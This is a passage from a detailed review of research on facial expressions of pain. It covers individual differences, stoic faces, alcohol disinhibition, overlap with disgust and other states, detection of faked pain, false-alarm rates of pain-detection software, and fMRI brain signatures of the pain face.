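| Carla | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

In all three patients, the PSPI rises by 2 points when the pain rating rises by 2. But their average ratings are 3, 5 and 7 and their average PSPI scores are 5, 1 and 5, so the correlation between the averages is zero. A PSPI of 4 corresponds to a rating of 2 in Ana and 6 in Carla. A nurse who knows that Ben's face is usually still would notice his score going from 0 to 2, but one who met him today would wrongly conclude that he was in less pain than Ana.

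In a heat experiment with 127 volunteers, faces moved clearly more during painful heat than during painless heat. Across people, however, the correlation between pain ratings and facial movement was only 0.145, too small to distinguish from chance in a group of that size.

*Sex differences in facial expressions of pain* (Schneider, Lautenbacher and Kunz, 2024) combined seven of the group's heat experiments, with 392 volunteers in total. Volunteers who rated their pain higher tended to move their faces more. The link was statistically significant but small, since the test result implies a correlation of about 0.16. Some volunteers made no facial response at all, and others grimaced strongly.

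In the combined data, women and men rated their pain almost identically, but the women's faces moved more, by 0.4 of a standard deviation. This was despite the women receiving slightly milder heat (48.4°C on average, against 49.2°C for the men) because their pain thresholds were lower. Software that raised an alert at one fixed level of facial movement would therefore miss more men than women with the same self-reported pain. Among the most expressive third of the volunteers, the correlation between pain ratings and facial movement was 0.25 for women and 0.02 for men. Schneider and colleagues suggest that expressive men use their faces like an alarm, which is either on or off. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from one subgroup, which was chosen by how much people's faces moved.

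These experiments may underestimate the correlation between facial expression and reported pain across people. The researchers set the heat according to each person's threshold so that everyone would feel a similar level of pain, and most ratings were around 7 or 8 out of 10. When everyone reports roughly the same pain, the correlation will be low however closely facial expression is linked to pain. Patients on a ward range from no pain to severe pain, so the correlation there might be higher. The pooled figure from Labus and colleagues, which includes patients, is only slightly higher.

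Most of the experiments on changes within one person compared painful heat with painless heat. They established that faces react when heat begins to hurt, but did not test whether facial expression increases as pain rises from 4 to 7, which a nurse would need to know when adjusting treatment. Clinical video datasets also show that PSPI scores, which are based on the face, often disagree with patients' own NRS ratings.

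### Different faces of pain

People in pain also differ in which facial movements they make. In *The faces of pain*, Kunz and Lautenbacher (2014) filmed two groups of volunteers (128 and 112 people) during heat pain and used cluster analysis, which groups similar cases together. They found four patterns of movement and a further group, which they called stoic, who showed nothing. The later study of shoulder patients used the same method. In both studies, the researchers first removed differences in how strongly people grimaced, so that the groups would reflect which movements people made.

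The table shows the share of people with each pattern. The last column is the highest PSPI a face could reach using only the movements listed.

| Pattern | Shoulder patients | Volunteers in heat pain | Highest possible PSPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed eyes alone | About 40% | Not found | 5 |
| Narrowed eyes and open mouth | About 20% | 20–29% | 5 |
| Narrowed eyes and wrinkled nose | About 20% | 37–53%, with lowered brows | 10, or 15 with lowered brows |
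| Narrowed eyes and lowered brows | About 10%, with closed eyes | 13–21% | 10, or 11 with closed eyes |
| No visible movement | About 10% | 15–23% | 0 |

Some volunteers who felt heat pain mainly raised their brows, perhaps because the sudden heat surprised them. Their PSPI score would also be 0, because the formula does not include raised brows.

Patients who showed only the most common pattern could therefore never score above 5 out of 16, however much pain they felt. Some people in that group may also lower their brows a little and score higher. But a clinician who reads a PSPI of 5 as mild pain wrongly assumes that everyone's face can produce the same range of scores. Kunz and colleagues recommend looking for narrowed eyes first and then for any one of the other signs, which suits these differences between patients better than adding up a fixed set.

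A person's pattern of facial expression during pain is only moderately stable. In the 2014 study, nearly two-thirds of people kept the same pattern in different social situations. The shoulder patients took their tests twice with a 20-minute break between, and 39% changed pattern. If software learned a patient's usual pain expression from one episode, the patient would often show a different one in the next.

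The five groups, including the stoic patients, did not differ significantly in how much the movements hurt, nor in age, sex, years of shoulder pain or use of painkillers. Only 12 patients were stoic in the first round of tests and 14 in the second, so the study could have missed a modest difference. But none of the 126 patients reported being free of pain throughout the tests, so some people certainly hurt without showing it. The figure of about 10% is probably too low for ordinary care, because the researchers chose the tests that produced the most facial movement, partly to limit the number of stoic faces.

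Nearly 80% of the shoulder patients had been injured more than six months earlier, which meets a common definition of chronic pain. However, the researchers filmed them during the sharp pain of having a sore joint moved, and describe the study as one of acute pain. Little can be learned from it about somebody lying still with a constant ache. Labus and colleagues found a closer link between behaviour and pain ratings in acute pain, so a camera is probably most informative when a carer is turning, washing or lifting the patient. A still face at other times is much weaker evidence that the patient is comfortable.

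### By-product or communication

Researchers explain these differences in two main ways. One is that the grimace is a by-product of pain. Pain sets off the facial muscles much as it makes a hand jerk back from a stove, and other people happen to see it. The other is that the grimace is communication, and people show pain because of the effect this has on others.

In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Williams argued that natural selection favoured a recognisable pain face because people who showed pain were more likely to get help, and those who noticed it were warned of danger. Kenneth Craig's social communication model focuses more on what happens between two people. In this model, one person feels pain and expresses it in words or behaviour, and another interprets the expression and decides what to do. Personal history and the social situation affect every step. A still face could therefore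 mean that there is little pain, that the person has learned not to show it, or that the person does not trust whoever is watching.

Newborns and several other species make movements similar to the adult pain face, as Prkachin and Hammal note, so people do not learn the basic movements by copying others. An evolved signal would also be present at birth, so this does not settle whether the pain face is a signal or a by-product, though it is sometimes taken as support for the by-product account. A better test is whether the expression changes depending on who is present while the pain stays the same. A signal might change in this way, but a simple reflex should not.

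The presence of other people can change how much pain shows in the face, though not always in the same direction. *Alcohol‐Induced Disinhibition of Facial Responses to Pain* (Lautenbacher, Horn‐Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same team in which people's faces responded more strongly to pain when their partner was present. Strangers can have the opposite effect. In a 1976 experiment by Robert Kleck and colleagues, volunteers receiving electric shocks showed less pain in their faces when they knew that someone was watching. They also reported less pain, so being watched may have changed what they felt or what they reported, as well as their expressions. In the German heat experiments, an experimenter always sat in the room, out of direct eye contact. Some of the stoic volunteers might have grimaced if they had been alone or with a friend.

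People can also change their faces on purpose. In 1991 Craig and two colleagues asked patients with chronic low back pain to react naturally to a painful movement, to hide the pain, and to fake it. The patients hid it well, leaving at most slight traces around the eyes, and their faked expressions looked like exaggerated versions of the real one. In 2016 Kunz and colleagues cited earlier evidence that restraining the expression may also affect how a person processes the pain, which would make a stoic face and a low rating harder to separate.

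The *Pain E-motion Faces Database (PEMF)* contains short video clips of 68 people, each filmed while pretending to be in pain and while receiving real pain from a laser and from an algometer, a device that presses on the body with a measured force. Lowered brows and tightened lids were much more common in the posed faces than in either kind of real pain, with differences of 0.8 to 0.9 of a standard deviation. Dropped jaws were more common under real pressure than in the posed faces. Pretenders exaggerate the movements people associate with pain and neglect others. Software trained on actors will therefore learn an exaggerated face, but these results don't establish whether an observer can detect faked pain.

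The two accounts are compatible. Lautenbacher and colleagues propose that pain produces an urge to grimace and that parts of the brain restrain this urge, with a strength that depends on the situation. On this view, a facial score reflects both the strength of the pain and the strength of the restraint, and an observer who sees only the face cannot separate them.

### What alcohol does to the pain face

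If restraint matters, weakening it should make people grimace more without increasing their pain. Alcohol loosens people's control over their movements, so Lautenbacher and colleagues tested 41 healthy social drinkers aged 30 to 60 in three sessions on different days. At each session they drank a cocktail with no alcohol, a lower dose or a higher dose, in random order. The researchers sprayed alcohol on the rim of the placebo glass so that the drinks smelled alike. The higher dose raised breath alcohol to an average of 0.72 per mille, just under the drink-driving limit in England and most US states.

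Before and after the drink, each volunteer received ten painful and ten painless heat pulses on the forearm. The painful pulses were 3°C above the volunteer's pain threshold, which the team measured again after the drink. The volunteers rated each pulse from 0 to 10, and FACS coders scored their faces without knowing which drink each volunteer had taken.

Pain ratings stayed at around 8 out of 10 in all three sessions, but facial responses to painful heat rose after the higher dose of alcohol, though not after the lower dose or the placebo. The team had expected alcohol to dull the pain slightly and lower both ratings and facial responses. Lowered brows and raised lips accounted for most of the increase, and eye tightening hardly changed. Alcohol did not change facial responses to painless heat, so it did not simply make people more animated.

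To check whether weaker restraint was responsible, the researchers gave the volunteers a test of eye movements. When a circle appeared on one side of a screen, the volunteers had to look to the other side, resisting the eyes' tendency to jump towards it. After the higher dose they were slower and made more mistakes. Volunteers who slowed down more also tended to show a larger increase in grimacing, with a correlation of 0.32.

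That correlation only just reached statistical significance, and the number of mistakes had no such link with facial expression. Blinding was also imperfect, because 93% of the volunteers could tell that they had drunk alcohol after the higher dose. Expecting to be drunk probably doesn't explain the results, though, since 59% also believed the placebo contained alcohol, and their results did not differ from those of the other volunteers. More seriously, the conclusion depends on the pain ratings. If alcohol made people worse at using the scale, their pain might have risen without their ratings rising. Their pain thresholds did not change either, which counts against this, but thresholds are also self-reported.

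If the experiment's result holds, comparing patients with themselves would not fully correct a facial score. The comparison would remove the lasting differences between Ana, Ben and Carla, but not changes in a person's restraint. In the experiment, the same people reported the same pain but had more active faces after a few drinks. In an emergency department, an injured person who has been drinking could therefore get a higher facial score than they would sober. Lautenbacher and colleagues warn staff not to assume that a patient who grimaces strongly but gives a modest pain rating is deliberately exaggerating.

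## Whether the pain face is specific to pain

Some people feel pain without showing it, and others grimace without being in pain. How often a grimace is mistaken for pain depends on how often people make the same movements for other reasons. A nurse can see that a patient has just smelled something foul, but software that receives only the image of the face lacks that context.

### Movements that pain shares with other states

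None of the usual facial movements of pain occurs only in pain. The table compares them with the faces that psychologists have proposed for negative emotions and the movements that coders have recorded in disgusted people.

| Movement in the pain face | Other states that share it |
|---|---|
| Brows lowered (AU4) | Anger, disgust, sadness, some versions of fear |
| Eyes tightened (AU6 or AU7) | Anger, disgust |
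| Nose wrinkled or upper lip raised (AU9 or AU10) | Disgust |
| Mouth opened (AU25, AU26 or AU27) | Disgust, fear, surprise |
| Eyes closed (AU43) | Sleep |

Fear and sadness also involve movements that pain usually lacks, such as raised upper lids in fear and lowered lip corners in sadness. Anger and disgust involve fewer such movements, so they are harder to tell from pain.

Physical effort may be just as hard to distinguish from pain, but researchers have compared the two less carefully. An adult who struggles out of a chair may frown and screw up their eyes. Patients are also most likely to strain while a carer is moving them, which is when a camera would otherwise be most useful. None of the experiments below included effort as a comparison.

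### Pain and disgust in the same people

Kunz, Peter and colleagues (2013), in *Pain and Disgust*, filmed 60 young adults during the group's usual heat pulses and while they looked at pictures. Some pictures showed disgusting things without injuries, such as mouldy toast or vomit, and others showed wounds or mutilation. Nobody asked the volunteers to act, so their expressions were spontaneous. On average they rated the painful heat and the disgusting pictures without injuries as equally unpleasant and arousing, so differences between the two sets of faces should reflect the kind of experience rather than its strength.

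| Movement | Appearances per 100 painful heat pulses | Per 100 disgusting pictures without injuries | Per 100 pictures of injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes tightened | 52 | 31 | 36 |
| Brows lowered | 24 | 28 | 38 |
| Mouth opened | 24 | 7 | 10 |
| Lip corners pulled up, as in a smile (AU12) | 17 | 21 | 6 |
| Nose wrinkled or upper lip raised | 8 | 11 | 14 |

Suppose that a person is equally likely to be in pain or disgusted, and makes each movement at most once per episode. If they lowered their brows, the probability that they were in pain would be 46% (24 out of 24 + 28), which is lower than the 50% we started with. It would be 63% if they tightened their eyes and 77% if they opened their mouth. The PSPI includes brow lowering and eye tightening but leaves out mouth opening, the strongest of the three signs.

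Combinations of movements helped somewhat to distinguish pain from disgust. Tightened eyes, alone or with lowered brows, made up nearly two-thirds of the facial responses to pain. Disgusted people were more likely to lower only their brows or to raise the upper lip. But the most common combination in both states was lowered brows with tightened eyes.

Kunz and colleagues found that pain and disgust produced different mixtures of facial expressions across 60 people. They concluded that an observer could tell the two apart without words or context, but this goes further than their data, because they did not test whether a person or a program could sort the individual clips. Using pictures to provoke disgust may also have exaggerated the difference, because people have to keep their eyes open to look at a picture. The volunteers blinked about half as often at the disgusting pictures as during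 painful heat. People don't need to keep looking when they smell something foul, so a patient disgusted by a soiled dressing might look more like a patient in pain than these volunteers did.

### Pain mixed with another emotion

Patients often feel pain and an emotion together. In *Facial representations of complex affective states combining pain and a negative emotion*, Tessier, Mazet and colleagues (2024) asked 28 adults in Quebec to read short stories about a character in pain. In some stories the character was also angry, disgusted, afraid or sad. The volunteers showed how the character would look by moving sliders that controlled a computer-generated face and by posing in front of a webcam. Software measured the action units in the webcam photographs.

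The researchers then trained a small neural network to identify from the action units which of the five kinds of story each face corresponded to. It was right for 46% of the computer-generated faces and 33% of the posed ones, compared with 20% expected by chance. Among the computer-generated faces, it did best on pain with sadness (70%) and worst on pain with disgust (21%, close to chance). Tessier and colleagues describe the faces for anger, disgust and pain as almost indistinguishable.

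The team averaged the strength of the main pain movements into an index similar to the PSPI, and the index was lower for pain with fear or sadness than for pain alone. If patients' faces behave the same way, a frightened patient would get a lower pain score than a calm patient in equal pain. So the overlap with other emotions can cause missed pain as well as false alarms.

The experiment is a limited test of specificity because every story included pain, so the network never had to tell a person in pain from someone who was only angry. Confusing the two is the mistake that matters on a ward. The volunteers were also showing what they thought a face should look like. They smiled more when posing pain alone than when posing any of the mixtures, but did not put a smile on the computer-generated faces. Their idea of a face in pain therefore left out a movement that they made themselves and that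 Kunz and colleagues saw in 17% of painful heat pulses.

Studies of patients suggest the same overlap. Tessier and colleagues cite a study of people with chronic jaw pain in which 14% showed the typical anger face and 21% the typical disgust face during a painful examination. In another study, of patients having blood taken, movements typical of anger and disgust accounted for 64% of the variation in pain movements. Some of that overlap is built into the scoring, because lowered brows count towards both pain and anger. It is also unclear from these studies whether the patients felt anger and disgust as well as pain, or whether pain alone moved the same muscles.

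Human observers also often mistake pain for disgust, although they do better than chance. *The role of spatial frequencies for facial pain categorization* reports that people often confuse sadness with pain too, even though sadness was the easiest emotion to distinguish from pain on the computer-generated faces in Quebec.

### Pain and sexual pleasure

Observational studies have reported that people make almost the same face in pain and during orgasm. In *Distinct facial expressions represent pain and pleasure across cultures*, Chen, Crivelli and colleagues (2018) tested whether people picture the two faces differently. Forty white Europeans and 40 Chinese people who had recently arrived in Britain each watched 3,600 short animations of a face making a random combination of one to four movements. They classified each animation as pain, orgasm or something else. The researchers used these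 answers to work out which movements made each person see pain and which made them see orgasm.

A statistical classifier told the imagined faces of pain from those of orgasm with 96% to 99% accuracy in both groups, and 104 new observers also distinguished them well. Both groups pictured pain in much the same way, with lowered brows, raised cheeks, a wrinkled nose, a raised upper lip and stretched lips. Both imagined raised brows at orgasm, but the Europeans added wide eyes and an open mouth, and the Chinese volunteers added a smile.

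Chen and colleagues then compared these imagined faces with 11 published studies of people in pain and three of people having an orgasm, all of them Western. The real faces of pain and orgasm overlapped much more than the imagined ones. Most studies of both states reported lowered brows (AU4), raised cheeks (AU6), a raised upper lip (AU10), closed eyes (AU43) and an open mouth. The first four movements cover every term of the PSPI formula, so a face at orgasm could in principle get the maximum score of 16. A high PSPI score therefore need not mean that the experience is unpleasant.

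In both this study and the one in Quebec, computer-generated faces separated the states better than human faces did. People can believe that pain looks more distinct than it does, so developers who train and test a program on acted or animated faces should expect lower specificity with patients. Spontaneous expressions are the better test if the comparison group includes people who are upset or disgusted as well as people who feel little.

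### False alarms at the bedside

How much imperfect specificity matters depends on how many patients are in pain. Suppose software raises an alarm for 80% of patients in pain (a sensitivity of 0.8) and stays silent for 80% of the others (a specificity of 0.8). The table shows the results for two wards of 100 patients.

| | Ward with 20 patients in pain | Ward with 70 patients in pain |
|---|---|---|
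| In pain, alarm | 16 | 56 |
| In pain, no alarm | 4 | 14 |
| Not in pain, alarm | 16 | 6 |
| Not in pain, no alarm | 64 | 24 |
| Alarms that are right | 16 of 32 (50%) | 56 of 62 (90%) |
| Silences that are right | 64 of 68 (94%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |

The general formula for the share of alarms that are right, where prevalence is the share of patients in pain, is:

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

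Half of the alarms on the first ward are wrong, although the software classifies 80% of patients correctly. If each alarm sends a nurse to look at the patient, nurses make 16 unnecessary visits. If each alarm leads to a dose of morphine, 16 people get a drug they don't need. On the second ward, staff can mostly trust the alarms, but more than a third of the patients without an alarm are in pain, so a nurse who skipped those patients would miss 14 people in pain.

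Specificity also depends on the patients. Suppose that 40 of the 80 pain-free patients on the first ward are calm and 40 are frightened, angry or nauseous, and that the software gives false alarms for 2 of the calm patients and 14 of the upset ones. That gives the 16 false alarms in the table and a specificity of 0.8. If all 80 were upset, there would be 28 false alarms and 16 true ones, so only 36% of alarms would be right. A developer who had tested the software only on calm volunteers would have measured a specificity of 0.95. Specificity would be lowest on wards where distress is common, including those for people with dementia.

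Frequent scanning produces more false alarms. If the software checked a pain-free patient five times a day, with an independent 20% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one that day would be 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). In practice, the errors would probably cluster in the same people, such as a patient whose brows are always low. Most patients would then have few false alarms, but staff would soon learn to ignore alarms for the others, even when those patients were in pain.

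### Faked pain

Deliberate faking is the hardest test of specificity, because the person is trying to make a pain face. In 2014 Marian Bartlett of the University of California, San Diego, and three colleagues tested whether software could detect faked pain. Their volunteers felt real pain with an arm in ice water and pretended to be in pain with it in warm water. Smithsonian Magazine reports that human judges watched 50 videos of the volunteers, and PsyPost's *Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* reports 205 judges across two experiments.

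The judges were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In the second experiment, the researchers trained them with pairs of videos of the same person, telling them which was fake, and accuracy rose to about 55%. The software reached 85%. The mouth gave the best clue, according to Mueller in a university statement, *Computers See Through Faked Expressions of Pain Better Than People*. Fakers opened their mouths too regularly and with too little variation. Faked and real expressions mostly used the same muscles, so the useful information was in the timing, which a still photograph would not capture.

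An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions Displayed During Posed and Genuine Pain* (Littlewort, Bartlett and Lee, 2009), used the same ice-water task with 26 students, 20 of them women, and found a different clue. Software estimated 20 facial actions in each frame, then looked for patterns in them over the minute. The clearest difference between real and faked pain was in the brows. Nine students lowered their brows clearly more when faking, and none did so clearly more in real pain. The other 17 showed no clear difference, so the brows alone would not have identified most of the faking. A human coder who scored part of the video also found more brow lowering in the faked pain. Exaggerated frowning had already appeared in patients with back pain who were asked to fake, so this clue is better supported than the other.

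In the 2009 study, the software picked out the fake with 88% accuracy and 170 untrained observers managed 49%, but the software had the easier task. The observers judged each video as real or faked, while the software's figure came from choosing between a real and a faked video, where it erred only if the fake looked more genuine. If the software's scores for real and faked pain followed bell curves of equal width, 88% on pairs would correspond to about 80% on single videos. The sample was also small. If the 88% means 23 right out of 26, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 71% and 96%. The software still did much better than the observers, but its advantage was smaller than the gap between 88% and 49%.

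Alkhouli, Al-Nerabieah and Dashash (2023), in *Analyzing facial action units in children to differentiate genuine and fake pain*, studied a more realistic kind of pain. They filmed 300 Syrian children aged 6 to 9 during a dental injection in the lower jaw, then asked them to act out how it had felt. Human coders scored still frames from the videos. Pulled-up lip corners (AU12) and widened nostrils (AU38) were associated with faked pain at every level of severity. Closed eyes were associated with mild, moderate and severe faked pain, but with real pain only when it was severe.

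The finding about lip corners is doubtful, because the coders did not record that movement in any child during the real injection. A dentist was working in the child's mouth at the time, and the researchers had excluded several other lip movements because the injection might hide them. The coders also recorded a dropped jaw in only 7 of the 300 children, although all 300 must have opened their mouths for the needle. The coders evidently could not score the mouth during the injection as they did afterwards. Adults in real heat pain do pull up their lip corners fairly often, so a dentist who took a smile as a sign of faking would sometimes misjudge a child in real pain. Alkhouli and colleagues compared groups of faces and did not report how often their signs would classify an individual child correctly, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the 85%.

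Independent confirmation of that figure is hard to find. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, a 2026 review, mentions "a few studies" of genuine and faked pain and describes two, with accuracies of 85% and 88%. These match the results of the two San Diego studies, so they come from one laboratory and one way of causing pain. Current software would measure faces more accurately than the 2014 system, but that would not make up for the narrow range of people and kinds of pain studied.

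### Judging one person's honesty

University at Buffalo's publicity for the 2014 study, *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014), went well beyond the experiment. It listed security, job screening and law as possible uses, along with detecting patients who invent or exaggerate pain.

Even if the software's 85% accuracy held outside the laboratory, it would be too low to justify accusing anyone. Suppose that 20 of 200 people claiming compensation for pain are faking, and that the software classifies 85% of the fakers and 85% of the honest claimants correctly. It would flag 17 fakers and 27 honest people, so 61% of the people it flagged would be honest. In the experiment, half of the videos were fakes, so a flagged video was far more likely to be a fake.

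The errors would harm some people more than others. Katja Wiech, a pain researcher at Oxford, warned in IASP's *Decoding Fake Pain* that such software could misclassify people who express real pain in an unusual way. Unusual expressions are not rare, since many people change their pattern of expression from one episode of pain to the next. A program trained on healthy students could also wrongly label a patient as faking if the patient had learned to hold back a grimace or had a face weakened by a stroke.

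The ice-water task also differs from a disputed claim. Littlewort and colleagues analysed only the students who faked pain before they had felt the ice water. They argued that remembering a pain is a different task from imagining one. Most claimants have had months to learn what their pain feels like, and a dishonest claimant can rehearse. Many disputes also concern how bad a real pain is, and a claimant who exaggerates a genuine backache fits neither of the two categories the software was trained on.

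## What the pain face reflects in the brain

People can hold back a grimace, exaggerate one, or make much the same face in disgust, so video alone cannot show how closely a grimace depends on pain. Several research teams have therefore filmed volunteers in a brain scanner while applying painful heat, to find out what brain activity accompanies the expression. Two interpretations of the pain face predict different results.

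One interpretation is that facial expressions give information about pain that words do not. If so, a person's grimaces should coincide with stronger activity in brain areas that process pain, even when the heat applied and the person's pain ratings stay the same. Making the heat feel more painful should also change the person's expression.

On the other reading, a grimace is a movement, or a message to other people, that is only loosely linked to the experience of pain. If so, grimaces should mainly accompany activity in brain areas that produce or restrain movement. A brain pattern that predicts grimaces should be absent when someone is in pain but keeps a still face, and present when someone pretends to be in pain. Whether the grimace evolved as a signal is a separate question, because an evolved signal could be closely or loosely tied to pain.

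### How researchers build a brain signature

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which researchers use as a sign of brain activity. The scanner divides the brain into many thousands of blocks called voxels, each about 3.4 millimetres wide in the facial studies described here.

A brain signature is a set of weights, one for each voxel. To score a scan, researchers multiply the activity in each voxel by its weight and add up the results. Suppose a brain had only three voxels, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. If a heat pulse changed their activity by 2, 1 and 1, the score would be (0.5 × 2) + (0.2 × 1) − (0.4 × 1) = 0.8. If the third voxel changed by 3 instead of 1, the score would fall to 0.

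A program chooses the weights that best predict a known outcome, such as the volunteers' pain ratings. With thousands of voxels and only a few hundred heat pulses, some set of weights will fit almost any outcome by chance. Researchers therefore train the signature on some volunteers and test it on the rest.

### The Facial Expression of Pain Signature

Picard, Kunz and colleagues (2024), in *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain*, trained a brain signature to predict facial expression itself. They reanalysed scans of 34 healthy adults (average age 23) that members of the team had collected for a study published in 2011. Each volunteer received 16 painful heat pulses and 16 warm ones on the lower left leg. The team set the painful temperature for each person, aiming for a rating of 75 to 80 on a 0 to 100 scale where 50 marked the pain threshold.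 They then kept that temperature constant without telling the volunteers, who rated every pulse.

Two certified FACS coders recorded how often and how strongly each volunteer made the movements in the PSPI. The researchers multiplied the average frequency by the average strength to get one facial score per pulse. They took the logarithm of each score so that a few very expressive faces would not dominate the results. After they discarded 11 pulses for head movement, 533 brain scans of painful pulses remained.

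The program compressed the voxels into fewer shared patterns, then dropped the patterns that did not help. The team repeated the training ten times, each time using about 70% of the data and testing on the rest, with no volunteer in both parts. On average, the predicted and actual facial scores correlated at 0.54, and the predictions accounted for 22% of the variation in the scores. The signature overestimated the lowest scores and could not accurately predict the highest.

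Some of that accuracy may come from identifying which people are expressive rather than when they grimace. Pain ratings accounted for less than 1% of the variation in facial scores, but this rose to 74% once the statistical model allowed for differences between volunteers. In an earlier session, 13 of the 34 volunteers had shown facial responses to no more than a fifth of the painful pulses. A signature that distinguished these people from the others would be fairly accurate even if it could not predict when a given person would grimace.

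Picard and colleagues also scored the same scans with four existing signatures that other studies had trained on different outcomes:

| Signature | What researchers trained it to predict | Correlation with facial scores |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) | Reported pain as the strength of the stimulus changes | 0.06 |
| Stimulus Intensity Independent Pain Signature (SIIPS-1) | Reported pain that stimulus strength and the NPS do not explain | 0.07 |
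| Thermal Pain Aversive Signature (TPAS) | Negative feelings about painful heat | 0.05 |
| Pain value pattern (PVP) | How people weigh future pain against money | 0.02 |
| Facial Expression of Pain Signature (FEPS) | Facial scores | 0.54 |

None of the first four correlations differed reliably from zero. The team then compared the weights of the signatures using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the facial signature and the others ranged from 0.00 to 0.10. It was highest for SIIPS-1, and reached 0.20 or a little more in a few individual brain networks.

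The journal *eLife*, which published the study, judged it solid evidence that facial expressions contain information complementary to other pain-related brain processes. But the comparison with the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) shows less than it seems to. Tor Wager, who also worked on the facial signature, led the team that trained the NPS on 20 people, each of whom received heat at four strengths. The NPS tracks changes in heat strength well, but the strength never changed in this experiment. If it had varied, the NPS and the facial scores would probably have risen together, since people both report and show more pain when the heat is stronger.

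A journal reviewer asked for such an experiment, with several temperatures. Picard and colleagues replied that a constant temperature produced more grimaces and ensured that changes in the face did not simply follow changes in the heat. This is a good reason for the design, but the study does not show how closely facial expressions would match the NPS on a ward, where patients' pain ranges from mild to severe.

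### Movement or pain

Two results from Picard and colleagues suggest that the pain face reflects more than muscle commands. A model trained only on the primary motor cortex, which drives movement, predicted facial scores better than chance, but the whole-brain signature did significantly better. The whole-brain signature also gave positive weights to an area beside the secondary somatosensory cortex, which helps process pain.

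But the whole brain also includes areas that restrain expression. The signature had negative weights in several parts of the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that helps with self-control. Its advantage over the motor cortex could therefore come partly from detecting how strongly volunteers were holding back a grimace, rather than how much pain they felt.

During painful heat pulses that produced no facial movement, the brain signature's score was close to zero and no higher than during harmless warmth. The score rose only when the face moved, even though the skin was just as hot when volunteers didn't grimace. The signature would therefore miss pain in stoic people, as a camera does. This is partly because the training rewarded low scores for still faces, but a signature of pain itself should still have separated painful heat from warmth.

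The most useful test would be to scan people who are pretending to be in pain, or who are grimacing out of disgust or anger, but no one has done this yet. If the signature appeared in those scans too, it would be a signature of grimacing. All three reviewers raised the lack of such a comparison. Picard and colleagues agreed that it mattered but said they knew of no existing brain scans that would allow it. One reviewer pointed out that anyone can mimic the expression without feeling pain. The team answered that people can also exaggerate in words, which is true but doesn't tell us what the signature detects. The team also dropped the paper's original title, *Facial expression is a distinctive behavioural marker of pain processing in the brain*, after the same reviewer objected that the data did not support it.

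### Prefrontal restraint

The 2011 study compared brief heat pulses that made volunteers grimace with identical pulses that did not. When volunteers grimaced, areas that process pain were more active and the prefrontal cortex was less active. Prefrontal activity fell further in more expressive people. Activity also fell in the caudate nucleus, a deeper structure that works with the prefrontal cortex. In *Multiple faces of pain*, Vachon-Presseau, Roy and colleagues (2016) also filmed people in the scanner during painful heat, to study how chronic pain affects the brain's control of expression. Picard and colleagues cite that study as further evidence that facial responses are stronger when prefrontal activity is lower.

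Short heat pulses start suddenly, so some of the brain's response may be surprise. Kunz, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain mechanisms associated with facial encoding of affective states*, used longer stimulation to avoid this. They applied four two-minute periods of pulsating heat to volunteers from the 2011 study and analysed data from 23 of them. The volunteers rated the pain at 78 out of 100 on average, but their faces showed it for only about 142 of the 480 seconds, or 30%. The expressions came in bursts that lasted five seconds on average, and the longest lasted well over a minute and a half. The share is probably lower in the general population, since the researchers had excluded people whose faces showed nothing in an earlier session.

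During the bursts, activity rose in the motor areas and in several areas that process pain, including the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that receives signals from the leg, where the heat was applied. It also rose in the front of the mid-cingulate cortex and in the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain where electrical stimulation can cause pain. Activity fell in the prefrontal cortex. Kunz and colleagues suggest that grimaces may mark brief periods when the brain processes the pain more strongly, which would mean that the face gives information about pain. They could not check whether the heat hurt more during the bursts, because the volunteers gave only one overall rating after each two-minute period.

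The activity in the mid-cingulate cortex may also reflect effort. When doctors electrically stimulated that area in two patients, both described a challenge they had to push through. Lying still through two minutes of strong heat takes determination, so some grimaces in the scanner may have expressed effort. None of these studies included people who were straining without pain, so the scans cannot distinguish effort from pain any better than the videos could.

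Correlations between prefrontal activity and grimacing do not show which causes which, but a 2016 experiment by Anna Karmann's team changed the brain activity directly. The researchers used repeated magnetic pulses to make prefrontal areas less excitable, and the volunteers' facial expressions of pain became stronger. This fits the finding that alcohol strengthens the grimace while pain ratings stay the same.

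Kunz and colleagues attribute the prefrontal cortex's restraint of facial expression mainly to learning. On their account, babies grimace almost by reflex, and children gradually learn when to show pain as the prefrontal cortex matures.

The evidence for restraint in the scanner comes from fewer people than it might appear, because the 2011, 2023 and 2024 papers draw on one group of healthy young adults in Montreal. The 2024 paper also reuses the heat pulses from the 2011 one, so the negative prefrontal weights in the facial signature do not independently confirm the earlier finding. The direction of the effect also differs in the mid-cingulate cortex, where the 2023 study found more activity during grimaces but the facial signature has negative weights. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the area has distinct parts and each weight in a signature depends on all the others.

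### Raising pain by suggestion

A stronger test of whether the face gives information about pain is to change the pain without changing the heat. Kunz, Chen and Rainville (2020) did this in *Keeping an eye on pain expression in primary somatosensory cortex*. Before some of the scans, volunteers heard suggestions that the heat would feel more intense, worded to avoid making it seem more unpleasant. Intensity ratings rose from 71 to 77 out of 100, while unpleasantness ratings did not change significantly.

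Eye tightening rose from 68 to 100 occurrences per 100 pulses, and no other facial movement became more frequent. The volunteers whose eye tightening increased most also showed the largest increase in activity in the leg area of the primary somatosensory cortex and the largest decrease in the medial prefrontal cortex. The link with the somatosensory cortex remained after the researchers controlled for other facial changes, but a link with the motor cortex disappeared. Suggestions that the heat would feel more unpleasant did not increase eye tightening.

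This is the best brain-scan evidence that part of the face follows the experience of pain. The coder did not know which scans followed a suggestion, so the coder's expectations cannot explain the result. The volunteers' expectations might explain it, since people told that the heat will hurt more may rate it higher and tighten their eyes to match. The researchers chose the 23 volunteers from 60 candidates for being both suggestible and expressive, and analysed data from 22. Some areas that usually respond to pain, including the insula, became less active as eye tightening increased, which is hard to explain if the movement tracks pain as a whole.

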